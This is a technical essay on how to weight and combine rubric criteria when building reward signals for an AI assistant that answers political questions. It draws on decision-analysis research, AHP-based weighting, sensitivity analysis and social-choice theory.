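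Another bias appears when people weigh broad headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its criteria. If one heading has two criteria and another has five, all equally important, each criterion should get one seventh of the total weight, so the larger heading needs 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If people instead give the headings equal weight, each criterion gets 25% under the smaller heading and 10% under the larger. Marttunen and colleagues call this asymmetry bias. It works against concerns described in detail, whereas splitting bias favours them.

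### Weights in 61 real decisions

Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical choices. Marttunen and colleagues tested whether the same patterns occur in practice by collecting 230 weight profiles from 61 environmental and energy decisions. Each profile is a full set of weights from a person or group.

The share of objectives with a weight of 0.05 or less rose from 3% in lists of up to five objectives to 71% in lists of more than 15. The average top weight fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Some decline is inevitable because the weights must add up to 1, but the practical effect can be serious. In three cases with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight lightest objectives together weighed as much as the heaviest one.

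The researchers could compare large and small branches of the hierarchy in 103 profiles. In 71% of these, objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In 32%, the ratio of average weights roughly matched the ratio of branch sizes, as it would if people had given both branches about the same total weight.

They also looked at which branch contained the most important objective. In 20 profiles, the weight of the parent heading did not explain the objective's position, because another heading weighed at least as much. In 17 of those 20, the objective was in the smallest branch. This fits asymmetry bias, but arithmetic also contributes, because a heading with a modest weight can contain the top objective only if that weight is divided among few objectives. A branch may also be small because it contains one large concern, such as cost.

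The 96 weight profiles showed no sign of equalising bias, the tendency to give everything similar weight. The lowest-weighted main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest-weighted 0.43, and only 5% of profiles had nearly equal weights. Averages over large groups, however, tend towards equal weights, probably because people disagree about what matters most. This is one reason to be careful about averaging across groups.

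Marttunen and colleagues stress that nobody knows the true weights, because there is no independent measure of what a person wants. So where methods disagree, the patterns in the 61 cases could reflect real opinions, biases or both. The researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of hierarchy. Many come from Finland and Switzerland, and cases with more profiles count for more. For the political assistant, the safest course is to have people weigh the four criteria directly, with equally detailed descriptions, and to ask for some of the weights in two ways.

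### Where reward weights come from

Equal weights look impartial and can be set without asking anyone questions, but they are still a choice, and they depend on how someone divided up the list. Montibeller describes a British government tool for ranking animal health threats. Policymakers' swing weights clearly put public health first, but the final version weighted all four impacts at 25% each because different weights would have been politically difficult to justify.

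A technical argument for equal weights is that they average out judging errors. If the errors on all criteria are independent and equally large, the error variance of the total is proportional to Σwᵢ². *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of criteria, which for equal weights is the actual number. For the political assistant's weights it is 1/0.27, or 3.7 instead of 4. The unequal weights therefore increase the error variance only slightly, and a judge's errors are often not independent anyway.

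Developers can also choose the weights that work best in tests, though whoever picks the tests then decides the priorities. *RUBAS* (2026), a training method for safe agents, chooses weights this way separately for each type of data, so harmless requests can have different weights from others.

Another option is to fit the weights to people's choices. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), which covers writing for online shops, found that fitted weights agreed with human preferences 85.2% of the time when one set covered all tasks, 87.1% with a set for each category, and 89.0% with a set for each task. The task-level weights had an advantage because only they used preferences from the task itself. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), learned ways of combining judges' scores predicted preferences better than simple averages did.

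Fitted weights reflect past choices, including any preference for length or flattery. The weights fitted to rankings based on Claude's constitution contained a mistake of this kind. The people who made the choices also may not have reached them by adding up weighted scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examined 75,859 peer reviews for an AI conference, each with criterion scores and an overall rating. A strictly linear formula predicted the overall ratings worse than every more flexible version, and the effect of a higher score on one criterion depended substantially on the scores for the others. Weights fitted to such ratings are therefore averages over trade-offs that vary from case to case.

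Surrogate weights need only a ranking of the criteria, which people find easier to give than numbers. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys the formulas. For the criterion in place i of n, the main ones are:

- rank sum: a weight proportional to n + 1 − i;
- rank reciprocal: a weight proportional to 1/i;
- rank order centroid: the average of all sets of weights that fit the ranking.

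With four criteria, rank sum gives weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The centroid formula, which Fasolo and colleagues used for the weights in their simulation, gives a steeper drop, from 52% to 6%. In simulations by Barron and Barrett, the centroid picked the best option more often than the other two formulas or equal weights. Such results depend on which "true" weights the simulation draws, and Danielson notes that the centroid tends to favour the top criterion. No formula has become standard for turning a ranking alone into weights. The Simos method adds some information about strength by having people lay out the criteria as cards and put blank cards between them to mark larger gaps.

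### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons of two criteria at a time. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, apply it to rubrics with a language model making the comparisons. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), works as follows:

1. For each pair of criteria, the model reads the user's prompt and the rubric, and picks the more important criterion or neither. It does this in both orders.
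2. If criterion i wins both times, the entry aᵢⱼ in a table A is a fixed ratio α, and aⱼᵢ is 1/α. If the two answers differ or neither wins, both entries are 1.
3. The weights w are the principal eigenvector of A, the positive solution of Aw = λw with the largest λ. If all comparisons fit together perfectly, aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ for every pair.
4. With K criteria, λ equals K if the comparisons are consistent and is larger otherwise. ICW calculates (λ − K)/(K − 1) and divides it by the average for random tables of the same size.
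5. If the result exceeds a threshold, the model compares all pairs again with its earlier reasons in view. ICW keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

Suppose the model ranks accuracy first, fair statement and answering the question tied for second, and avoiding advocacy last. With α = 2, λ is 4.06 and the weights are 40%, 23%, 23% and 14%.

Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of weights on six sets of response pairs, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same. The table shows how often the better response scored higher. Each of the last two rows gives the results with one part of ICW removed.

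| Source of weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| Model assigns numbers | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 |
| Model assigns importance labels | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| Whitened | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| ICW | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
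| ICW, all pairs in one query | 78.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| ICW without revision | 79.0 | 60.7 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 75.2 |

Asking a model for all the weights at once was hardly better than using equal weights, and on two tests it was worse. ICW scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than equal weights and 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than the best of seven rival methods. Most of the gain disappeared when the model compared all pairs in a single query, which suggests that asking about each pair separately matters more than the eigenvector. Revision helped on five tests but made no difference on JudgeBench.

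The researchers chose α and the threshold separately for each test, which favours ICW. But ICW beat whitened weights on average across four of the tests at every α they tried from 2 upwards, so its advantage does not come entirely from tuning. The results also held for most combinations of models.

ICW weights were also better than equal weights as a training reward. The small model Qwen2.5-3B had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with ICW weights. The stronger Qwen3-4B had rates of 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. The comparisons used about 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt with GPT-4.1, but the developer of an assistant with four fixed criteria could make them once.

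### Old objections to Saaty's method

A common complaint about AHP is rank reversal, in which adding or removing an option changes the order of the others. *A modified axiomatic foundation of the analytic hierarchy process* (2020) argues that this should not happen when the judgements are consistent. ICW's tables are usually inconsistent, because a fixed ratio can't represent three levels of importance. If i beats j by a factor of 2 and j beats k by 2, i should beat k by 4, but the table has 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the order of the weights is still right as long as the comparisons contain no contradictions, such as i beating j, j beating k and k beating i. Adding a response can't change the weights, because ICW doesn't use the responses to calculate them.

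Adding a criterion can still change which response wins, even if the responses score equally on it and the order of the existing criteria stays the same. Suppose the only criteria are accuracy and fair statement, with accuracy judged more important and α = 2, so their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. Response P is 10 points behind Q on accuracy and 18 ahead on fair statement, so P loses. If consistent spelling is added as the least important criterion, and P and Q are equally good at it, the ratio of the accuracy weight to the fair statement weight falls to 1.59 and P wins.

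Other objections concern the numbers used to represent judgements. According to *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019), Genest and colleagues showed in 1993 that the order of the weights can depend on which number represents "more important". Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found that making every preference stronger by the same amount, as raising α does, can also reorder the results. The proof for ICW rules out such reordering only when the comparisons do not contradict each other.

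Mazurek and Calvo show that the geometric mean avoids the problem. When every preference is given the same ratio α, each criterion's weight is proportional to α raised to the power (wins − losses)/K, where K is the number of criteria, so the order depends only on wins and losses. *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited* (2017) notes that the geometric mean and the eigenvector method give the same weights for three criteria. For four or more, the geometric mean is simpler and safer.

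A reward needs the right ratios between weights as well as the right order, because trade-offs depend on the ratios. *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) sets out a second requirement, that a stronger preference should produce a larger ratio of weights. ICW always meets this requirement, but only because it records every preference as equally strong. The ratio α also caps the top weight at α/(K + α − 1). With K = 20 criteria and α = 2, the most important criterion can have at most 9.5% of the total weight, so the other 19 can easily outweigh it. Yang and colleagues designed ICW partly to prevent minor criteria from outweighing important ones.

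The most serious objection is that the model compares criteria without being given their ranges. This matters less for yes-or-no criteria, which range only from not met to met, but failing on accuracy could still mean either one wrong date or an invented study. It would be better to ask whether a response that fails criterion i in a stated way but meets j is worse than one that meets i but fails j in a stated way. Each comparison would then be a comparison of swings. For a contested target, stakeholders should answer the question themselves.

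### When the weights decide the outcome

Different sources of weights lead to different judgements of the two invented answers on the minimum wage. Response A is restrained but thin, and response B is better researched but tells the user how to vote. In the table, the rank formulas give fair statement more weight than answering the question, and ICW gives them equal weight.

| Source of weights | Accuracy | Fair statement | Answering | No advocacy | Total of A | Total of B |
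|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 82.5 | 73.8 |
| Original weights | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Rank sum | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| Rank order centroid | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| ICW, α = 1.5 | 33% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| ICW, α = 2 | 40% | 23% | 23% | 14% | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| ICW, α = 4 | 55% | 19% | 19% | 7% | 79.5 | 87.8 |

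All three ICW rows use the same judgements about which criterion matters more. The winner depends on α, which nobody asked the stakeholders about.

Weights matter so much here because B is ahead on three criteria and far behind on the fourth. In the Swiss wastewater data, by contrast, most criteria correlated positively and the weights mattered much less. To see how large the difference can be, suppose all four criteria vary equally and every pair has the same correlation. One stakeholder uses the original weights, and another swaps the weights on accuracy and advocacy. The correlation between their totals is then:

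| Correlation between each pair of criteria | Correlation between the two stakeholders' totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.85 |
| −0.3 | −0.02 |

At 0.5, the two stakeholders have little reason to argue about weights, while at −0.3 their rankings are almost unrelated. A check on a random sample of responses can therefore be falsely reassuring if most of them differ only in general quality. The developer should also test pairs of responses that force a choice, such as a blunt answer and a cautious one.

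A practical check has four steps:

1. Find the switching point. Vary one weight at a time, scaling the others to fit. If B leads by L points without a criterion and trails by D points on it, the winner changes when its weight reaches L/(L + D). For advocacy, that is 15/(15 + 80), or 15.8%.
2. Compare the switching point with the likely error in the weight. The stakeholders' 15% is less than one point away, while changing the reference attribute moved the middle weight by six points in the Delft experiment of Sun and colleagues. The result for A and B is effectively a tie.
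3. Try many sets of weights at once. If all possible weights are equally likely, B wins with 40% of them. Among those that rank the criteria as in the table, B wins with 94%. Anyone who ranks advocacy first prefers A whatever the exact numbers.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred pairs, and show stakeholders those in which the winner changes easily.

Danielson mentions SMAA, a family of methods that uses the third step to support decisions without settling on one set of weights. B wins with 94% of the weights that fit the ranking, but the stakeholders' own weights are very close to the point where B loses. The percentages are not probabilities that B is better, because there is no reason to treat all weights as equally likely.

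Changing the weights may not affect a model in training the way it affects a fixed set of responses. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective was much easier than another, changing the weights did not always have the intended effect. The model kept improving on the easier objective unless the difference in weights was large enough to offset the difference in difficulty. Trade-offs can also become more important as training continues, because a model can often improve on several criteria at once early on, but when those gains run out, it can improve on one only by doing worse on another. The developer should therefore repeat the check on responses from later in training, and run short training trials with the lowest and highest weights on advocacy that stakeholders would accept. If both trials produce the same amount of electioneering, the developer can find out why before returning to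 the argument about the exact weight.

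## Keeping disagreement between stakeholders visible

Stakeholders who share a concern may still weight a criterion differently because they disagree about the facts. Suppose one stakeholder gives "no unrequested advocacy" 15% of the weight and another gives it 35%. They may care equally about elections but disagree about whether an assistant's recommendation changes anyone's vote. An experiment could answer that question, but a compromise weight of 25% would leave it unresolved. The developer should therefore find out what stakeholders disagree about before combining their weights.

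### Five kinds of disagreement

| What people disagree about | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether a voting recommendation changes votes | Evidence, or a check that either answer leaves the ranking the same |
| The meaning of a criterion | Whether a refusal is "fair" to both sides | Sample responses, a clearer definition, or two criteria instead of one |
| Which criteria belong | Whether respect for tradition should count | Asking why it matters, and letting people who don't care give it a weight of 0 |
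| Weights | How much accuracy makes up for a voting recommendation | No analysis, unless the same response wins either way |
| Whether to trade at all | Someone would accept no gain in exchange for a voting recommendation | A fixed limit, if nobody insists on the opposite one |

People can sometimes leave a factual disagreement open. In the food safety workshop that Montibeller ran for two UN agencies, some experts worried about unreliable evidence. The group varied the doubtful scores on a shared screen until the experts were satisfied that the ranking was robust. The workshop began with two criteria, trade and burden of disease, and the group agreed on two more during the discussion.

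Even graders with the same instructions can disagree about what a criterion means. Anthropic had Claude and GPT-5 grade pairs of political answers for "even-handedness". According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, both answers in some pairs were helpful, but one side's case was more persuasive or clearer. Claude marked these pairs as lacking even-handedness, and the two graders seemed to emphasise different parts of the instructions. The developer can settle the disagreement by deciding whether equal helpfulness is enough.

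Adding a criterion does little harm if people who don't care about it can give it no weight. That option doesn't help when two groups agree that a criterion belongs on the list, but one wants to reward the behaviour, such as declining to give an opinion, and the other wants to penalise it.

Evidence cannot settle how heavily to penalise a voting recommendation relative to accuracy. With the original weights, response B beats response A by 0.75 points. If a stakeholder swaps the weights on accuracy and advocacy, A wins by 18.25 points. Averaging the totals from both sets of weights gives A a lead of 8.75 points, but a developer who records only the average loses the information that one stakeholder prefers B.

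### When someone refuses to trade

For some people, no gain in accuracy would make it acceptable for an AI to recommend how to vote. Psychologists call such a commitment a protected value. Scores can be added up only if no improvement is infinitely more valuable than another, and a protected value breaks that condition.

A very high weight can make a criterion work like a protected value, but it leaves little weight for the other criteria. Suppose the judge scores advocacy in steps of 0.1. For the smallest step down to outweigh every possible gain on the other criteria, the weight w must satisfy 0.1w > 1 − w, so it must be above about 0.91. Accuracy, fairness and answering the question would then share less than about 9%. A fixed limit that rejects any response containing a voting recommendation protects the same value without changing the other weights.

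The developer should check whether the refusal is as absolute as it sounds. It can ask whether the person would accept one faint hint of a preference in a million answers if this corrected thousands of factual errors. A person who would accept this gives the concern a high weight, and it can be weighed against other concerns as usual, but a person who still refuses holds a protected value, which needs a fixed limit.

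Fixed limits can also conflict. If one group says the assistant must never discuss abortion and another says it must never refuse a political question, no response to a question about abortion can satisfy both. Somebody has to overrule one of the groups, unless the two demands turn out to share a reason.

### Two companies' measures of political bias

Even careful teams can choose different criteria for the same goal. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a way to measure whether an assistant treats politics fairly, and their criteria only partly overlap.

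OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each response on five axes:

- user invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms;
- user escalation: amplifying the political stance in the question;
- personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own;
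- asymmetric coverage: favouring one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one;
- political refusals: declining to engage without a reason that OpenAI's Model Spec accepts.

The grader then gives one final score from 0 to 1 that reflects all five axes, where lower is better. The grader therefore decides how to weigh the axes against each other, as it would with a merged criterion, though OpenAI also examines the axes separately.

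Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers in pairs. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from opposing political positions. A Claude model grades three things:

- even-handedness: whether both requests get answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
- opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with caveats;
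- refusals: whether the model declines to help.

The definitions imply that each test would miss faults that the other would catch.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's axes | Anthropic's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other, each on request | Missed, because neither essay need show a fault by itself | Caught by even-handedness |
| Stirs up angry users on both sides equally | Caught by user escalation | Largely missed, because the treatment is equal |
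| Tells every user that it shares their political opinion | Caught by personal political expression | Largely missed, for the same reason |
| Omits caveats from a one-sided essay that the user requested | Not a fault | Lowers the score for opposing perspectives |
| Gives both sides equally false figures | No axis for accuracy | No measure of accuracy |

A developer could run both tests and catch more faults, but that would not settle whether a one-sided essay needs caveats. A student preparing for a debate may find the caveats a nuisance, while someone worried about propaganda may want them in every essay.

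The choice of test also affects how good a model looks. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. On Anthropic's even-handedness measure, GPT-5 scored 89%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), Grok 4 (96%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%). These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, since Claude had a system prompt (standing instructions) to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none.

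Anthropic still used the same three measures in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. An even-handedness score this high leaves little room for improvement, but it doesn't show whether the model has faults that affect both sides equally.

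Agreement between graders doesn't settle what even-handedness means. Anthropic notes that models graded it more consistently than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. Some of the human disagreement may be carelessness, but some may come from different ideas of what even-handedness requires, and a consistent model judge would hide those differences.

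### Averages and minimums across groups

Once stakeholders agree on definitions and facts, the remaining conflict is about whose priorities count. In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size judge responses on two criteria, answering the question and avoiding advocacy. The answer group gives these criteria weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the restraint group gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

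| Response | Scores (answering, no advocacy) | Answer group | Restraint group | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with voting advice | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Partial answer with a slight slant | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, which has the same effect as averaging the groups' totals. The full answer and the refusal then tie at 0.50 and beat the compromise, even though each is one group's last choice. Scoring each response by the lowest total any group gives it selects the compromise instead.

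Other rules fall between these two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities (how much each person values an outcome). Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but the first has higher Nash welfare. In the table, the products are 0.16 for each extreme and about 0.20 for the compromise, so Nash welfare also selects the compromise.

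The rules differ in how good a compromise has to be before they select it. If the compromise is worth c to both groups, the average selects it when c is above 0.5, Nash welfare when c is above 0.4, and the minimum when c is above 0.2. At c = 0.21, under the minimum rule, one group would lose 0.59 so that the other could gain 0.01. The main objection to the minimum rule is that it ignores how much everyone except the worst-off group loses.

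Using the minimum also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. A group with 1% of the users counts as much as one with 60%, and recognising one more group with extreme views can change the result for everyone. The method also relies on 0.45 meaning the same level of satisfaction to both groups, which nobody can check directly.

Groups may also exaggerate their priorities. Suppose the choice is between responses scoring (0.60, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.60). With honest weights, the lowest group score is 0.40 for both. If the answer group claims to care only about answering, the lowest group score for the second response falls to 0.35, and the first response, which the answer group prefers, wins. The same exaggeration would work under averaging, so it is no reason to prefer the average.

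A random choice can score higher than the compromise. Choosing the full answer or the refusal with equal probability gives each group 0.50 on average, compared with 0.45 from the partial answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general method, the maximal lottery, which is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank responses X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three groups then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance, so the disagreement remains in the target. But two users who asked the same political question could then get different responses by chance, which would be hard to defend to either user.

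All these rules give the same result when one response is best for every group. If the assistant can give a full answer without voting advice, both groups give that answer a score of 1. The developer should therefore look for better responses before asking any group to compromise.

### A minimum over criteria is a different rule

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum to balance criteria rather than groups. For each turn in a conversation, a model produces eight candidate replies, and a judge, Llama-3.1-8B, scores each one on progress with the task and on emotional quality. The method ranks the replies by the lower of their two scores, and training favours the highest-ranked reply over the lowest-ranked one. The sum of the two scores breaks ties.

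Across 406 turns of emotional support conversations, the lower of the two scores averaged 0.64, up from 0.37 for a model trained only to imitate human supporters. Both criteria improved, and the average gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. These figures combine the effects of using the minimum and of further training, and the same small judge chose the training examples and graded the results. In a price negotiation test, the trained model's gain over the base model was smaller, from 0.583 to 0.657.

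Ranking answers by their lowest score on any criterion also selects the partial answer in the invented example. It would do so even if both groups had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and preferred the full answer, because it ignores weights. It can therefore prevent neglect of a criterion without protecting any group of people.

### When the weights come from votes

When developers fit a reward model to people's choices instead of asking them for weights, training combines conflicting preferences using a voting rule that nobody chose. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the model could score each response independently, standard reward training would rank responses by Borda count, which is how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones.

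In the example with two groups, all three responses win half their comparisons, so they tie. Votes record which response each person prefers but not how strongly, so an evenly split vote looks the same whether people are nearly indifferent or strongly opposed. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. The developer should therefore ask each person for several comparisons and record who made each one.

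Voting theory suggests that combining stakeholders' rankings will be difficult. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces the modern field to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that, with at least three options, no method of combining rankings can accept every possible set of rankings, always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options by people's views of that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging weights, which uses more information than rankings, but averaging assumes that different people's points are comparable.

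Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a further problem with linear rewards. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. They tested two axioms, or basic requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can produce, the reward produces it.

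Standard training can violate both. It adjusts the weights to minimise a penalty, such as ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) for each time a person prefers response a to response b.

An invented case, adapted from their proof, shows how a response everyone prefers can lose. Two thirds of people give one point for each unit of evidence and one for each unit of firmness in the conclusion. The other third dislike firm conclusions and don't care about evidence. Everyone compares responses P, Q and R, and the developer fits the weights to their choices. The model later produces response S.

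| Response | Firmness | Evidence | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.40 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.47 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but S gets a lower reward. Each pairwise vote among P, Q and R splits two to one, and the majorities agree on one ranking, so the best fit puts equal gaps between their rewards. P and Q differ by one unit of firmness, while Q and R differ by one unit of firmness and one of evidence. The gaps can be equal only if evidence has a weight of 0, even though most people value it and nobody objects to it. Ge and colleagues prove that an option everyone prefers can get the lower reward even when the unanimous comparison is in the training data.

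The fault comes from fitting weights to votes, not from adding up scores. If the developer asks both groups for their weights and averages them by group size, firmness gets 1/3 and evidence 2/3, and S beats R by one point. Averaging stated weights always preserves a unanimous preference, because if every group's weights give S a higher total than R, the averaged weights do too.

### How far the proposed repairs go

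A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles as voters, so a unanimous preference means one response is better by every principle. They prove that a less helpful and more toxic response can still get the higher reward when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width of two or more units. The proofs construct data for which training fails, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

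Hollender and Kraiczy attribute this to a limit on how far training can separate responses overall. Comparisons that are common, or whose responses differ greatly, have more influence on which responses are separated, so training can override a unanimous preference about a small or rare difference. They prove that linear rewards are Pareto optimal if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly, all differences have the same size, and at least two voters differ. Real data will not meet these conditions exactly, but a developer can move closer to them by adding comparisons in which only the evidence changes.

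Majority consistency fails even with such ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this property is desirable, because with two camps it requires the reward to follow a camp completely if its share is 51% and to follow the other camp if its share is 49%. When stakeholders disagree about the target, the minority would then have no influence on the reward.

Ge and colleagues proposed an algorithm that satisfies both axioms, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

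1. Count how many other responses each response beats by a majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. Consider only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score that any of these rankings places first.
4. Fill the remaining places in the same way, keeping the earlier ones fixed.

The algorithm also guarantees that a response ranked first by most people comes first, and that a winning response still wins if it gains support. It runs in a reasonable time, but it requires data on which preferences are unanimous and which responses majorities prefer. A developer could estimate this from a sample. The axioms concern only the order of the responses, so they don't determine the size of the gaps between rewards, which affects training.

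A deeper problem is the assumption that a linear reward can reproduce every person's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose only feature has values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature. These are two of the six possible orders, and neither can represent the ranking of someone who likes the middle response best.

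They therefore add a correction to the reward of each response:

r(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c

Here x_c lists the features of response c, θ contains the weights, and ε_c is a correction called slack. The method finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible without creating a cycle. Slack isn't available for responses the model hasn't yet written, so training can use only the weights. A second version chooses weights that make fewer errors without slack. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, it produced 16.12% fewer violations than standard linear training, so most violations remained.

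A developer can also use slack to look for missing criteria. If every group prefers one answer but the answer's rubric scores don't account for the preference, the correction will be large. People may be reacting to something that nobody listed, such as condescension.

### Four ways to act on the disagreement

The developer can train on a single averaged reward, which gives everyone the same behaviour. This suits an assistant that has to give one public answer, and averaging stated weights at least preserves any preference that all groups share. But the average depends on how much each group counts. A company might count its users equally, while a public body might count citizens, including those who never use the assistant. Whoever is responsible for the assistant should make that choice openly and publish each group's total beside the average.

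Separate weight profiles avoid much of the sacrifice. In the example with two groups, each group could have its favourite response, worth 0.80, instead of a shared compromise worth 0.45. Users should choose their own profile, because an assistant that guesses their politics may tell them what they want to hear. But profiles don't satisfy people who care about what others are told. Someone who objects to a company swaying elections will still object if voting advice goes only to people who chose a profile that allows it.

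Hard limits suit protected values that nearly everyone shares and rules that the law imposes. They also prevent a large group from outvoting a small one on something the small group cannot accept. Each limit binds people who disagree with it, so a body they can hold to account should set it, not the engineer who writes the grading instructions. Governments may also set conditions as customers. A US executive order of July 2025 required language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral.

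Adjustable weights on the criteria let users change the balance themselves, and experiments on steering models this way suggest that it can work. OpenAI describes its aim as objectivity by default, with the user in control. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. The developer still has to choose the default weights, which many users will never change, and how far users can adjust them. If users can set the weight on accuracy to 0, they can request an assistant that gets no reward for telling the truth.

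For the political assistant, these options can work together. A floor on accuracy would apply to everyone, stakeholders would agree on default weights for the other criteria, and users could ask for more or less opinion within a published range. The developer should also keep each group's scores for the same set of responses, so that it can see if, for example, the restraint group's total falls during training while the average rises.

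## Checking the criteria before and during training

The tests so far compare the political assistant's criteria with one another. They can show that two criteria overlap or that a weight is fragile, but not that the list leaves out something people care about. To find such gaps, the developer has to compare the total score with judgments from people who don't use the list.

### Comparing the score with people's overall judgments

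Before training, the developer scores a few hundred responses on the four criteria. People who have not seen the criteria then rate each response as a whole, from 0 to 100, and give their main reason in a sentence. A regression finds the straight line that best predicts these ratings from the total score V:

predicted rating = a + b × V

The residual is a response's actual rating minus its predicted rating. In an invented example where a is 10 and b is 0.8, a response with a total of 85 has a predicted rating of 10 + 0.8 × 85 = 78. People rate it 50, so the residual is −28. Several of them write that the response talks down to them, which the total could not reflect because no criterion covers condescension.

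Some residuals will be large only because people differ. The developer should worry when the same reason keeps turning up among the largest ones.

| What the developer finds among the largest residuals | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Many people give a reason that no criterion covers | A missing concern | Ask why it matters, then add a criterion or a grading note |
| People mention a listed criterion, but the judge scored it differently | The judge or the wording | Edit responses to test the judge, and rewrite the instructions |
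| People accept every criterion score but not the total | The weights or the combining rule | Repeat the questions about swings and independence |
| One group rates the responses too high and another too low | A dispute between stakeholders | Keep separate results for each group |
| The residuals follow length or formatting | A real wish for detail, or a habit | Compare versions with the same content and different lengths |

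A single regression for everyone can hide disagreement between groups. If the same kind of response has a residual of −12 in one group and +12 in another of equal size, the overall average is zero. The developer should therefore calculate residuals separately for each group. Not every pattern should become a criterion. For example, rewarding the preference for length in the PRISM ratings would mostly produce longer answers.

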